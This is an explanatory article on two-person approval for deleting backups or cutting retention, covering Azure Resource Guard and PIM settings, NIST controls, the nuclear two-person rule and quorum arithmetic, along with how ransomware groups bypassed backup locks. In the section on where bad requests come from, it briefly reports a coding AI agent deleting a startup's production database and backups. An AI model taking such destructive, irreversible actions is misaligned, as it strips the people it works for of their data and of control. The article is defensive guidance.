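# Multi-person authorization for deleting backups and shortening retention

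## How backups get destroyed and what a second approver changes

In backup software, multi-person authorization is a rule that certain operations run only after someone other than the requester approves them. The protected operations are those that can leave an organisation with nothing to restore: deleting backups, shortening the time the system keeps them, or switching off the settings that prevent either. Vendors call the feature multi-user authorization, dual authorization or four-eyes approval, among other names, but its parts are much the same across products. A requester asks for a protected operation, and one or more approvers agree or refuse. The quorum is the number of approvals required from the eligible approvers, so "2 of 3" means two approvals from a pool of three.

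Adding a second approver is fairly easy, but it is harder to make sure that person catches a harmful request, which can come with a sensible-sounding reason. That depends on what the approver sees and exactly what the approval covers.

### Recovery points, retention and vaults

The glossary entry *backup* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a backup as a copy of files and programs made to help recovery if necessary. Each stored copy is called a recovery point and holds the data as it stood at one moment. Cloud providers keep recovery points in vaults, which are containers that hold the copies together with their settings. AWS's *Backup creation, maintenance, and restore* (2025), the manual for the backup service in Amazon's cloud, gives the example of a company that groups its financial records for fiscal year 2020 in a vault.

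Storage costs money, so almost nobody keeps every recovery point for ever. Retention is how long a backup stays in the vault before the system deletes it automatically. Microsoft says that in Azure Backup, its cloud backup service, the first backup of a virtual machine copies everything, and each later one copies only the blocks of data that have changed. A clean-up job regularly removes expired recovery points and merges any blocks that later ones still need into the next recovery point. The surviving copies therefore stay complete, and the organisation loses only the ability to go back to the expired recovery points.

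Two settings guard against premature deletion. Soft delete keeps deleted backups recoverable for a set period, which in Azure is 14 days by default and which customers can extend to 180. Immutability is stricter and stops anyone from changing or deleting a backup before its retention ends. It also has to block cuts in retention, or an administrator could bring the end date forward. In an example in Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*, an administrator tries to cut the retention of daily backups from 35 days to 30 and gets an error. An administrator can turn off immutability in Azure unless the setting has been locked, which makes it permanent.

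### Deleting, and letting the system delete

The obvious way to destroy backups is to delete them. In Azure, an administrator can do this with one operation, "stop protection and delete backup data", which ends a machine's future backups and deletes all its recovery points. If soft delete is on, there are at least 14 days to undo the operation; otherwise the data is deleted immediately.

The other way to destroy backups is to shorten their retention period, which needs no delete command. Suppose a company backs up a server daily and keeps each copy for 30 days, so the vault holds 30 recovery points. If someone changes the policy from 30 days to 3, the new limit applies to existing copies as well as future ones. This leaves 27 of the 30 copies past their expiry date, and the next clean-up removes them. An accepted answer on Microsoft's support forum (2021), given to a customer worried about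 having done this by accident, describes the same sequence, in which the service marks the recovery points for pruning and the next clean-up job deletes them.

The three remaining copies are intact but go back only three days, so if an intruder corrupted the data last week, all three contain the corruption.

Products put some limits on how far retention can be cut. According to Microsoft, Azure requires at least seven days of retention for daily virtual-machine backups, so a 30-day retention can be cut only to 7, which removes 23 recovery points. Azure's soft delete also covers most recovery points lost to a retention cut, and an administrator who notices in time can restore them by raising the retention again. Soft delete does not cover log backups for SQL Server and SAP HANA databases in this way. AWS allows shorter retention. Its *Changing your retention period* gives a range of 1 to 35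 days for continuous backups, which allow a restore to any moment in the retention window. For Amazon's managed databases, retention can be set to 0 days, which turns off automated backups and, according to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, deletes all the existing ones.

Attackers can also use expiry rules to delete data. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, gave this technique its own entry in September 2024. Its *Data Destruction* (2024) describes an intruder who has permission to edit the expiry rules of a cloud storage container and sets everything in it to delete after one day.

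Approvers may find a dangerous retention change harder to spot than a dangerous deletion request. A request to delete every backup of the payroll server is obviously alarming, but changing a retention setting from 30 to 3 looks like an attempt to reduce the storage bill, and quite often it is. The approver sees the danger only by working out how many recovery points would be lost, or if the product displays that number. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2024, lists both changes to global retention periods and mass deletion requests as events that should raise an alert, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

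### Why not just lock everything?

Locked immutability makes a second approver almost unnecessary for the backups it covers, but the organisation can never delete those backups early. It pays to store every copy until expiry, including the backups of a server it scrapped months ago, and it cannot shorten a retention period that turns out to be a mistake. Organisations do have legitimate reasons to delete backups and, unlike a lock, an approval rule can allow those deletions.

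Without the lock, though, whoever administers the vault can usually remove the protection and then delete the data. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* illustrates this with a tabletop exercise at Contoso, a fictional company. In the exercise, an attacker gets one backup administrator's login through a phishing email, weakens the protections, deletes all the backups, removes the vault and launches ransomware, all within 30 minutes.

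Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025) describes an attack on a large enterprise by an extortion group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501. The group took over an account with the highest administrative role, copied the victim's data out, and began deleting disk snapshots, virtual-machine restore points, storage accounts and backup containers. Locks and immutability policies blocked some deletions, so the group deleted several of the locks and policies too. Where immutability still protected the data, the group tried encrypting the data and deleting the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

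The NCSC points out that soft delete gives no protection if an attacker deletes everything and nobody notices until the soft-delete period runs out. An attacker can also shorten that period beforehand where the settings allow it. Microsoft now enforces soft delete by default, but in regions where that enforcement is still in preview, a caller using an older version of the API can turn soft delete off and delete backups immediately.

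The NCSC suggests forbidding all destructive requests from the customer's own accounts, human or machine, and authorising exceptions through a separate channel agreed in advance. An attacker would then have to compromise two systems. Requiring a second person's approval inside the backup product is a milder version of this control. An attacker can still get that approval by giving the approver a false reason, so Microsoft overstates the protection a little when it says that an attack needing one login becomes one needing collusion between several people.

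### Where bad requests come from

A harmful request can come from an honest mistake, a dishonest insider, an outsider using a stolen login, or an AI agent acting wrongly. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a cloud provider's interface. *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat*, from the backup software vendor Commvault, ranks accidents by insiders above malice as a cause of data loss, but gives no figures. More usefully, it observes that one person acting alone can start either kind of loss. A second approver removes that weakness in principle for all four sources, but whether it works in practice depends on a different condition for each.

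A second approver can catch a mistake only if they see what the change will do, not just what it is meant to do. In 2020, a retention policy at the accounting firm KPMG erased the personal chats of 145,000 Microsoft Teams users. In the reconstruction by Office 365 for IT Pros, *When a Teams Retention Policy Goes Bad and Data Disappears* (2020), an administrator meant to exclude one user from the policy but applied it to everyone. The article suggests having someone qualified check such a change before it takes effect. That would have helped if the checker had looked at the edited policy, but one who read only "exclude one user" would have had no reason to object.

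Some mistakes never produce a request at all. Google staff setting up a private cloud for the Australian pension fund UniSuper in early 2023 left one field blank. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, and when the year was up it deleted the private cloud. No warning went to the customer, Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains, because the customer had not asked for a deletion. An approver on duty that day would have had nothing to approve. The useful moment for a second look was a year earlier, at the blank field. (UniSuper's separately stored backups survived and helped it recover.)

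A second approver can stop a dishonest insider only if the two are not colluding. Druva's *Large Microsoft 365 customer incident proves you need backup* mentions a former Cisco employee who deleted 456 virtual machines. One colleague who refused approval could stop such an act, provided the deletion went through a system that required a second person's approval. Because two people can conspire, the NIST control on deleting backups, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, suggests rotating the approving duty among staff.

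Vendors most often advertise a second approver as protection against a stolen login, but this works only if the thief can't also use the approver's account. The group Storm-0501 planted a backdoor that let it sign in as almost any user in the victim's directory. If the requester and approver both had accounts in that directory, the group could plausibly have sent the request under one name and approved it under another.

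Every route an AI agent can take to the data must require approval, and the agent's own login must not have permission to give it. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the startup PocketOS in April 2026.

### Multi-factor login checks one person twice

Two-person approval serves a different purpose from multi-factor login, in which a user gives a password and then, say, a code from a phone, though people sometimes take it for a stronger form of the same thing. Valik (2024), in *Dual Authorization in Storage and Backup Systems*, explains that multi-factor login verifies a single user by several means, while dual authorization stops any single user from acting alone. Multi-factor login doesn't stop a careless or dishonest administrator, who passes the phone check because they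 are who they claim to be.

The phone check does not always stop an attacker who has stolen passwords. Storm-0501 first tried to sign in as several privileged users and failed, because it had their passwords but could not satisfy the other login conditions. It then found a non-human administrator account with no second factor registered. The group reset the password, signed in, and, when prompted, registered a second factor that it controlled. From then on it passed multi-factor login every time.

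### How many approvers?

One approver may be fooled, so an organization might require more. The arithmetic below uses illustrative inputs, not measured ones, chosen to make the pattern visible.

Suppose a harmful request goes to n approvers, each of whom wrongly approves it with probability p, independently of the others. The request passes if at least k of them approve. The probability of that is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

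C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. Take three approvers and p = 0.1. If any one approval suffices and all three review the request, it fails only when all three refuse, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. It passes 27.1% of the time. That is worse than having a single approver, who would pass it 10% of the time, because the requester now gets three chances to find someone careless. Requiring 2 of 3 brings the figure down to 2.8%: three possible pairs, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, plus the 0.001 chance that all three approve. Requiring 3 of 3 leaves just that 0.1%.

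Legitimate requests have to get through too. If each of three approvers has a 0.8 probability of responding and approving (some may be on holiday or asleep), the same formula gives a legitimate request a 99.2% chance of passing when one approval is required, 89.6% for two and 51.2% for three. Requiring all three would block nearly half of legitimate requests, and staff start looking for ways around a rule like that. Enlarging the pool is a better option. If three of five approvers must agree, a harmful request passes 0.9% of the time and a legitimate one 94.2%, both better than with two of three.

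These results assume that the approvers decide independently. If one of the three rubber-stamps requests, approving them without checking, then under a 2 of 3 rule the requester needs only one of the other two to approve, and the harmful request passes 19% of the time instead of 2.8%.

Shared error does more damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three approvers misunderstand a harmful request in the same way, and that they all approve it when this happens. They might all have read the same false reason for the request, or the same summary that mentions one user when the change affects 145,000. The chance of failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × P, where P is the figure from the formula above, so it stays at or above 5% however small P gets.

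| Approvals needed | Harmful request passes, independent errors only | Harmful request passes, with 5% shared error | Legitimate request passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 99.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 94.2% |

If all the approvers rely on the same false information, no quorum can bring the failure rate below 5%, however many people the company adds. Under independent errors, going from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3 cuts the failure rate by a factor of 28. With the shared error included, the rate falls only from 7.7% to 5.1%, and the stricter rule still blocks just as many additional legitimate requests. Reducing the shared error from 5% to 2% while staying at 2 of 3 would lower the failure rate further, to 4.7%, without blocking any more legitimate requests. That requires at least one approver to check something the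 requester did not write, such as the number of recovery points the system is about to remove or confirmation from the server's owner.

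## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons and its spread to computer systems

The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone from working on a nuclear weapon alone, and requires both people present to know the job well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Military documents also call it the two-man rule, the two-person concept or two-person control. Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s, but software versions often require a second person without requiring that this person understand the work.

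### How the rule began

Fred Iklé (1958) wrote *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* for RAND, then an Air Force think tank. He proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing under the wrong conditions. In a later article, *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, he recalls that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one and could have set it off. He says his study also recommended having two people in charge of critical controls at all times. RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, and by his account the Air Force general Curtis LeMay then pushed through every recommendation.

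Iklé is describing his own influence here, which calls for some caution, but the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* also dates the rule to the late 1950s. In *Two-Person Control*, a history written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Pedersen (2017) found no military document on the subject before June 1962. President Kennedy issued a memorandum that month on permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons.

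Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes for those locks: to guard against a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to any group or foreign power that seized it. A second person helps mostly with the first. If an armed group already has the weapon, two guards may be no better than one, and the lock has to prevent its use. Similarly, in backup systems an approver can stop one bad administrator, while locked immutability still protects the backups if an intruder controls both people's accounts.

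### A second person who can spot the mistake

The military's general rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, amended 2021), requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed" and must understand the applicable safety and security requirements.

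The two-person rule requires the second person to be able to detect an incorrect step, because presence alone gives little protection. If a guard watches a technician open a warhead but can't tell a correct step from sabotage, the technician is nearly as free to sabotage it as if alone.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) requires each team member to hold a certificate of personal reliability, complete training in nuclear safety, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The team may break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but war-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. Backup teams could define emergencies similarly, since a requester can easily claim that a request is urgent.

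The two-person rule seems to have required two people before it required that they be able to detect a wrong act. Pedersen found a 1979 report for the Navy that called for two-man access but did not mention detection, whereas Air Force instructions have repeated the detection requirement since at least 1993. Some official definitions still omit it. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* requires only that no lone individual have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset, although the department's detailed manual does require people who can recognise a wrong act. A basic approval feature in backup software could meet the short definition, but an approver who accepts a cut in retention without realising how many recovery points it removes would not meet the manual's requirement.

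The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also restricts who may serve on a two-person team. Nobody with access to a category of secret information called Sigma 14 may serve on a team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers the weapons' vulnerability to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways around their protections. The instruction does not explain the ban, but a likely reason is that such a person could do more damage in a short time and could more easily fool a partner. The military wants people who understand the work but do not know how to defeat the safeguards. By the same reasoning, an administrator who can switch off a backup product's approval requirement is a poor choice of approver.

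### No-lone zones and keys out of reach

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. In *Notes from the No Lone Zone*, computer scientist Matt Blaze describes a day he spent in 2009 at a preserved launch site for the Titan II, a US nuclear missile in service from 1963 until the 1980s. Everywhere underground except the kitchen, sleeping quarters and toilet was a no-lone zone, even for the crew on duty. The safe that held the launch keys and codes had a combination lock and two padlocks, one belonging to each launch officer.

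To launch the missile, the two officers had to operate keyed switches at the same moment, on consoles ten feet apart. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are deliberately placed too far apart for one person to turn both within the short interval allowed. Blaze nevertheless thought the keys might be largely symbolic, because someone left alone with the equipment could probably get past them. If so, the protection came mainly from having a colleague in the room who would see the tampering.

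The launch keys are also a poor model for approvals that require judgement. Blaze describes a checklist that crews had drilled until it was reflexive, with no step for deliberation. The second officer was there to prevent unauthorized launches and was not supposed to reconsider an order that came through the proper channel.

Submarine launch procedures offer a better comparison with backup approval. Pedersen, drawing on a 1987 Brookings Institution study, reports that the whole crew heard an announcement when launch orders arrived. Two teams of officers, neither of which included the commanding officer, the weapons officers or the navigator, then verified the orders. A captain therefore could not start a launch just by announcing an order. The verifying officers looked at the order itself, much as a backup approver might read the actual policy change instead of relying on the requester's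 summary.

### Banks, two keys and computer security

Two-person control is older than nuclear weapons, and Pedersen traces it to the protection of money. In one of his earliest cases, from 1855, the South-Eastern Railway shipped gold from London in safes with two locks and arranged the keys so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves working with railway insiders took wax impressions of both keys and stole the gold. By 1914, a safe-deposit company had told the US Supreme Court that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, one held by the customer and the other by the company.

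Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into the standard teaching of computer security with their paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles, separation of privilege, is that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust and flexible than one needing only one. If different programs, organisations or people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers, and they give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

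The principle is broader and weaker than the nuclear rule because a key can belong to a program, and a program can check that a condition is met without evaluating whether the operation is sensible. The claim about deception is too strong, since the same lie can fool both key holders.

Some later systems kept the two-key idea almost literally. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 shares reveal nothing. The mathematics enforces the quorum, so no administrator can waive it. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, uses this method to protect a recovery key for the security of the domain name system, and at least five holders of shares must take part to recover the key. The method guarantees that enough shares are present, but not that their holders had a good reason to provide them.

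In 2008, Potter, Bellovin and Nieh tried something closer to the nuclear rule. In their system, ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), two administrators make the same change separately, each in a clone of the system, instead of one approving the other's change. The change takes effect only if the results match. According to Pedersen, the researchers tested this by asking users to plant a back door (a hidden way in) without telling them what kind. Everyone chose a different type or location, so no two changes matched and ISE-T caught them all.

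That is an impressive result against people acting alone, and the second administrator has to understand the task well enough to do it. Colluding administrators can still agree on the same back door, as Pedersen notes. Two honest administrators would also pass if they both followed the same bad instruction, such as a ticket telling them to set retention to 3 days. ISE-T compares what the administrators did, so somebody still has to check whether the ticket was right.

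### The NSA after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's classified documents. Security rules are hard to apply to system administrators because their job often requires permission to read, copy or change almost everything. Within weeks the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for them. That July, Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, compared the rule to the one for nuclear weapons.

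An August 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general examined the NSA's progress on seven measures for controlling privileged access. The *New York Times* obtained a redacted copy in 2017. The NSA had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it lacked guidance on managing the keys and did not consistently lock its server racks. It had introduced a stricter two-stage login for system administrators but had not extended it to all high-risk users. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorized to transfer data, and it had not fully deployed technology to monitor privileged users.

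The rule was thus applied most fully at the door of the machine room, where it most resembles a no-lone zone. This makes it harder for one person to walk out with a disk, but does little to stop an administrator who logs in from elsewhere, which is how most people would delete a backup. A company that adopts the rule the NSA announced has to decide which of the administrator's commands need a second person. It then has to block ways to bypass that requirement, which is likely to take longer than choosing the commands.

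### What the federal standard asks for

NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, applies the two-person rule to backups. Its system backup control, CP-9, includes an enhancement, CP-9(7), under which an organisation must enforce dual authorization for deleting or destroying backup information. The organisation specifies which backup information this covers.

In its accompanying explanation, NIST calls for two qualified individuals to carry out the task, with the skills or expertise to judge whether the proposed deletion fits the organisation's policies and procedures. This resembles the military's detection requirement but is narrower, because a deletion can comply with the written policy and still be harmful, for instance when someone has just edited that policy. NIST also advises rotating the duty among staff so that two people have less chance to conspire.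 Banks and casinos have a similar practice. Blaze says that many organisations move trusted staff around and assign jobs at the last minute, so that nobody can predict who the second person will be.

CP-9(7) mentions only deletion and destruction, so an organisation could read it as excluding changes that shorten retention periods. Any organisation that adopts the control would do well to add those changes to its own version.

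Adopting CP-9(7) is voluntary for most agencies. NIST publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact, and none of them includes CP-9(7). The high baseline does include restore tests, separate storage for critical backups and cryptographic protection, but an agency can meet it in full while one administrator can still delete the backups alone. Agencies can add CP-9(7) where they judge the risk high enough.

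### Can a second guard make things worse?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure for three reasons. Each new guard is another potential insider threat. Guards can also relax because others are on watch, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, managers who feel safer can overcompensate by taking bigger risks.

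Shirking is the most worrying of the three for backup approval. Suppose one approver, who knows that nobody else will check, catches 90% of harmful requests. With a second approver, and a veto for each, suppose both become less careful and each catches only 60%. If their errors are independent, both miss a request 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%, fewer than the single approver did. The second approver helps only if each still catches more than about 68%. The requester can also become less careful, and submit a half-checked change on the assumption that the approver will find any mistake.

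The insider problem applies less directly to computer systems. A new guard at a nuclear site gets close to the material, whereas a new approver may only be able to agree or refuse. Also requiring that person's consent creates no new way to delete anything. But if any one person in a pool can approve a request, enlarging the pool makes a harmful request more likely to pass. Overcompensation is easy to imagine. A company might turn on approval and then grant backup administrator rights more freely, or stop paying for a separate copy.

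The reply to Sagan is that the military also trains and certifies both people and, under the Department of Defense manual, inspects the units that handle weapons at least every 24 months. Choosing people from different departments helps too, because they have less reason to assume that the other person got it right. In the casino practices that Pedersen reviews, the people who agree on a count of cash come from different parts of the organisation, and often one of the observers works for the state's gaming commission. Pedersen also cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency that the two people should swap roles to reduce complacency.

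These measures plausibly limit shirking, but organisations apply them unevenly. Blaze notes that Titan crews trained together and shared shifts for months or years, presumably because the Air Force valued smooth teamwork. Drug manufacturers require two people to handle controlled ingredients, yet the security managers in a study that Pedersen cites relied on the assumption that licensed professionals would not risk their licences. In the Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow in 1983, an employee told the robbers which two guards each knew part of the vault's combination, and the robbers threatened both until they gave in. Making it harder to predict which guards would be paired might have helped there, though training would hardly have done so.

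As Pedersen concedes, nobody can count the thefts and sabotage that a second person deterred, so the nuclear record can't show how large Sagan's effect is. Researchers have better data from hospitals, where they have measured double checks on medicines.

### What an approval button can leave out

A partner standing beside a nuclear weapon can see a technician reach for the wrong component and object before anything happens, whatever the paperwork said. Someone approving a change to backups generally sees a request, perhaps on a phone or in another country, and only as much of the operation as the product displays. Remote checking has some advantages. Pedersen reports that some US military laboratories that handle dangerous germs prefer cameras or roving observers to a second person in the room, because rooms are small and the extra person costs money and faces the same germs. But a camera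 still shows the work itself, unlike a one-line description of a deletion.

The competence requirement is easier to lose because software can't readily test for it. A product can confirm that the approver's account has the right role and isn't the requester's, but not that the approver understands incremental backups or knows which server runs the payroll. A company may well pick approvers for seniority, or choose someone in security who has never restored a database. The U.S. Air Force would not put such a person on a two-person team, because it requires each member to know the task and to have finished the training.

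Two officers who turn keys together consent to one act at the moment it happens, so neither can use the other's consent later. Software often separates the approval from the act. An approver may agree at ten in the morning to an operation that the requester runs alone that afternoon, by which time the circumstances or the requester's intentions may have changed. The delay does little harm if the approval covers one exact operation, such as deleting three named recovery points, and the system refuses anything else. If the approval instead gives the requester a few hours of extra permission, the approver has agreed to everything that permission allows, including deletions that were not in the request.

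## Azure Backup's Resource Guard

In Azure Backup, an approver authorizes an operation by temporarily giving the requester a role on a Resource Guard, a separate Azure object that belongs to a security administrator. Once a vault has a guard, a protected operation on that vault runs only if the requester has a role on both the vault and the guard. Backup administrators normally have no role on the guard. To delete backups or shorten retention, they request one, an approver grants it for some hours, and they then carry out the operation alone.

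The guard is separate because of how Azure assigns rights. A subscription is a container for cloud resources that a company manages and pays for together. A tenant is an organisation's directory of user accounts and can have many subscriptions. Journey of the Geek's *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard* (2022), a practitioner's blog post, explains that an intruder with Owner rights over a subscription, which allow everything in it, can destroy both the running systems and their backups. Microsoft introduced the guard in 2021 so that a company could keep part of the necessary permission elsewhere.

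### From request to deletion

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The security administrator creates the guard, in the same Azure region as the vault, and chooses which operations it protects.
2. The security administrator gives the backup administrator the Reader role on the guard. A reader can see the guard but can't use it to unlock anything.
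3. The backup administrator links the vault to the guard. From then on, protected operations fail for anyone who has rights only on the vault.
4. When a protected operation becomes necessary, the backup administrator asks for the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard. (MUA stands for multi-user authorization.)
5. The security administrator grants the role temporarily.
6. The backup administrator starts the operation. Azure Resource Manager, the service that handles management commands, checks that they hold the role and lets the operation through.
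7. The role expires, or the security administrator removes it.

The backup administrator has to link the vault in step 3, so a new vault has no second approver until the person the guard will restrict creates that link. In step 6, Azure Resource Manager checks only permissions. It cannot compare the operation being started with the reason the backup administrator gave for requesting the role.

Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Storage* defines the two stronger roles. Backup MUA Operator uses a wildcard to permit every action in Azure's data protection service, and it also lets its holder read settings. It does not let the holder delete the guard or assign roles. Backup MUA Admin is the role for the guard's owner, who can create, change and delete guards. A backup administrator who permanently holds either role, or the general-purpose Contributor role, on the guard needs nobody's approval.

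The operator role improves on the original design. When Microsoft (2022) described the feature for Recovery Services vaults, the older of Azure's two kinds of vault, the security administrator had to lend out the Contributor role. Microsoft's *Generally Available* announcement for Backup vaults, the newer kind, still named that role in October 2023. Contributor also lets its holder delete the guard, so anyone who borrowed the role to delete one backup could remove the control altogether. Microsoft now recommends lending only Backup MUA Operator, but a company that set up its guard in the early years may still be lending Contributor.

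### Which operations need the role

For Recovery Services vaults, the guard always protects two mandatory operations. The rest are optional. Protection is on by default for all but one of these, and the security administrator can switch it off. The list below combines the documentation with the longer list on Microsoft's training page.

| Operation | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Disable soft delete or security features | Mandatory | Removes the period in which deleted backups are recoverable |
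| Remove MUA protection | Mandatory | Disconnects the vault from the guard |
| Delete protection | Optional, on | Stops backups of an item and deletes all its recovery points |
| Modify policy | Optional, on | Shortens retention, or makes backups less frequent, in an existing policy |
| Modify protection | Optional, on | Puts an item under a new policy with shorter retention or less frequent backups |
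| Stop backup and retain data | Optional, on | Ends future backups and keeps existing ones |
| Disable immutability | Optional, on | Turns off the vault's immutability setting |
| Get backup security PIN | Optional, on | Changes the PIN for MARS, a Microsoft backup agent |
| Modify encryption settings | Optional, on | Changes the customer's encryption key, or switches to one |
| Delete hybrid container | Optional, on | Deletes the containers and data of three Microsoft backup tools, including MARS |
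| Restore | Optional, off | Restores data from a backup |

Requiring approval for deleting backups and reducing retention is optional in Resource Guard. A security administrator can exempt policy changes with one setting, which applies to every vault linked to that guard. To control retention, both "Modify policy" and "Modify protection" have to stay switched on. If the guard covers only changes to existing policies, an administrator could still shorten a payroll server's retention by creating a 7-day policy and moving the server to it from a 30-day one.

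Resource Guard can protect fewer operations on Backup vaults. The same two operations are mandatory, but Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* lists only one optional operation, "Delete backup instance", which removes the backups of one data source. It does not list reduced retention. A company that assumes its guard works the same way on both kinds of vault could leave its Backup vaults open to someone shortening retention, which destroys backups less noticeably than deleting them. It would need immutability or some other control to prevent this.

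### What the approver agrees to

Suppose a company keeps the backups of 40 servers in one Recovery Services vault, with the guard at its default settings. At 10 a.m., a backup administrator requests the Backup MUA Operator role for eight hours to delete the backups of a scrapped test server. The approver checks that the server is gone and grants the role. Five minutes later, the administrator has deleted the right backups.

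For the remaining 7 hours and 55 minutes, the administrator can delete the payroll server's backups, shorten retention for the other 38 servers, or turn off immutability if nobody has locked it, all without another request. Someone who has stolen the administrator's login can do the same without having to invent a reason, because the administrator has already given a good one.

The time limit also provides less protection than it appears to. Removing MUA protection is a mandatory protected operation, but the Backup MUA Operator role that the administrator received for the test server also unlocks it. If someone uses the eight hours to disconnect the vault from the guard, the role's expiry at six in the evening makes no difference, because the vault no longer has a guard. The approver thought they were agreeing only to the loss of one test backup, but they had also allowed the approval requirement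 itself to be removed during those eight hours.

Shorter periods reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If the company grants one eight-hour period a week, the role is active for 8 of 168 hours, or 4.8% of the time. A one-hour period reduces that to 0.6%. These figures apply to an intruder who tries at a random moment, but one who can wait will try again after each approval. An hour is also long enough to do serious damage, since the attacker in Microsoft's Contoso exercise needed 30 minutes for everything.

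In Azure, the requester specifies the item to delete only after receiving the role, so the approver never sees which item it is. Microsoft's *Unlock-AzDataProtectionResourceGuardOperation* documents the command that the requester uses to unlock a protected operation on a Backup vault, which takes the item's identity as a parameter. In products that queue each operation separately, approvers agree to a named deletion.

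Microsoft's training page describes the approval process in two different ways. According to its main text, every attempt at a protected operation generates a request, with context about the operation, for the guard's owner to approve. According to a note on the same page, the administrator asks to activate a role and, once an approver agrees, holds it for a period. The configuration guide supports the note. In its walkthrough, an administrator without the role gets a permissions error when trying to disable immutability and has to request the role in a different service before continuing.

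So the note is the better basis for planning. A company that relied on the main text might tell its approvers to check the operation in the request, but the only description there is whatever the requester chose to write.

Approvers can narrow the gap by requiring the stated reason to name the exact backups, removing the role as soon as the job is done, and comparing the vault's activity log with the request. Checking the log finds a bad deletion only afterwards, which may be good enough if soft delete is still on. A company can also give its most important vaults a separate guard. Because the role applies to one guard, permission to delete test-server backups would then not extend to payroll backups.

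### The settings that decide how good the check is

Administrators request the role through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), Microsoft's general tool for granting powerful roles temporarily. The security administrator makes the backup administrator "eligible" for Backup MUA Operator, meaning that they may activate the role when they need it but do not hold it until then. PIM was not built for backups, and most of what an approver can check depends on how someone configures it.

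Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* lists the settings for activating a role. The maximum activation length can be set from 1 to 24 hours. A written justification, a support ticket number and multi-factor login are all optional. PIM does not check the ticket number against any ticketing system, so a made-up number works. The user may not have to repeat multi-factor login if they have already passed it in the same session. After activation, they can use the role from a different device or location.

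The approver has little information for judging a request. A sample request in Microsoft's guide to approving directory roles, a closely related use of PIM, contains the requester's identity, the role, the scope, a duration of five and a half hours, empty ticket fields, and the justification "test". It has no field for the operation. Approvers also write a justification, and the sample in Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* is "Trusted User". These justifications are placeholders for programmers, not advice, but "Trusted User" is about the best an approver can write with so little information. It is a judgement about the person, and it is wrong whenever someone else is using that person's login.

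Approvers have a fixed limit of 24 hours to respond, after which the requester must submit a new request. Microsoft recommends appointing at least two approvers so that a response is more likely. A request still doesn't need two approvals, because the first approver to respond decides it.

Using the same illustrative figures as before, suppose each of three approvers wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time. The request then passes 10% of the time, the same as with one approver. If one of the three approves everything, and all three are equally likely to answer first, the harmful request passes 40% of the time (one third, plus two thirds of 10%), compared with 19% if two of the three had to agree. The real figure would probably be higher than 40%, since someone who doesn't read requests tends to answer them quickly. If that person answers first four times out of five, 82% of harmful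 requests pass.

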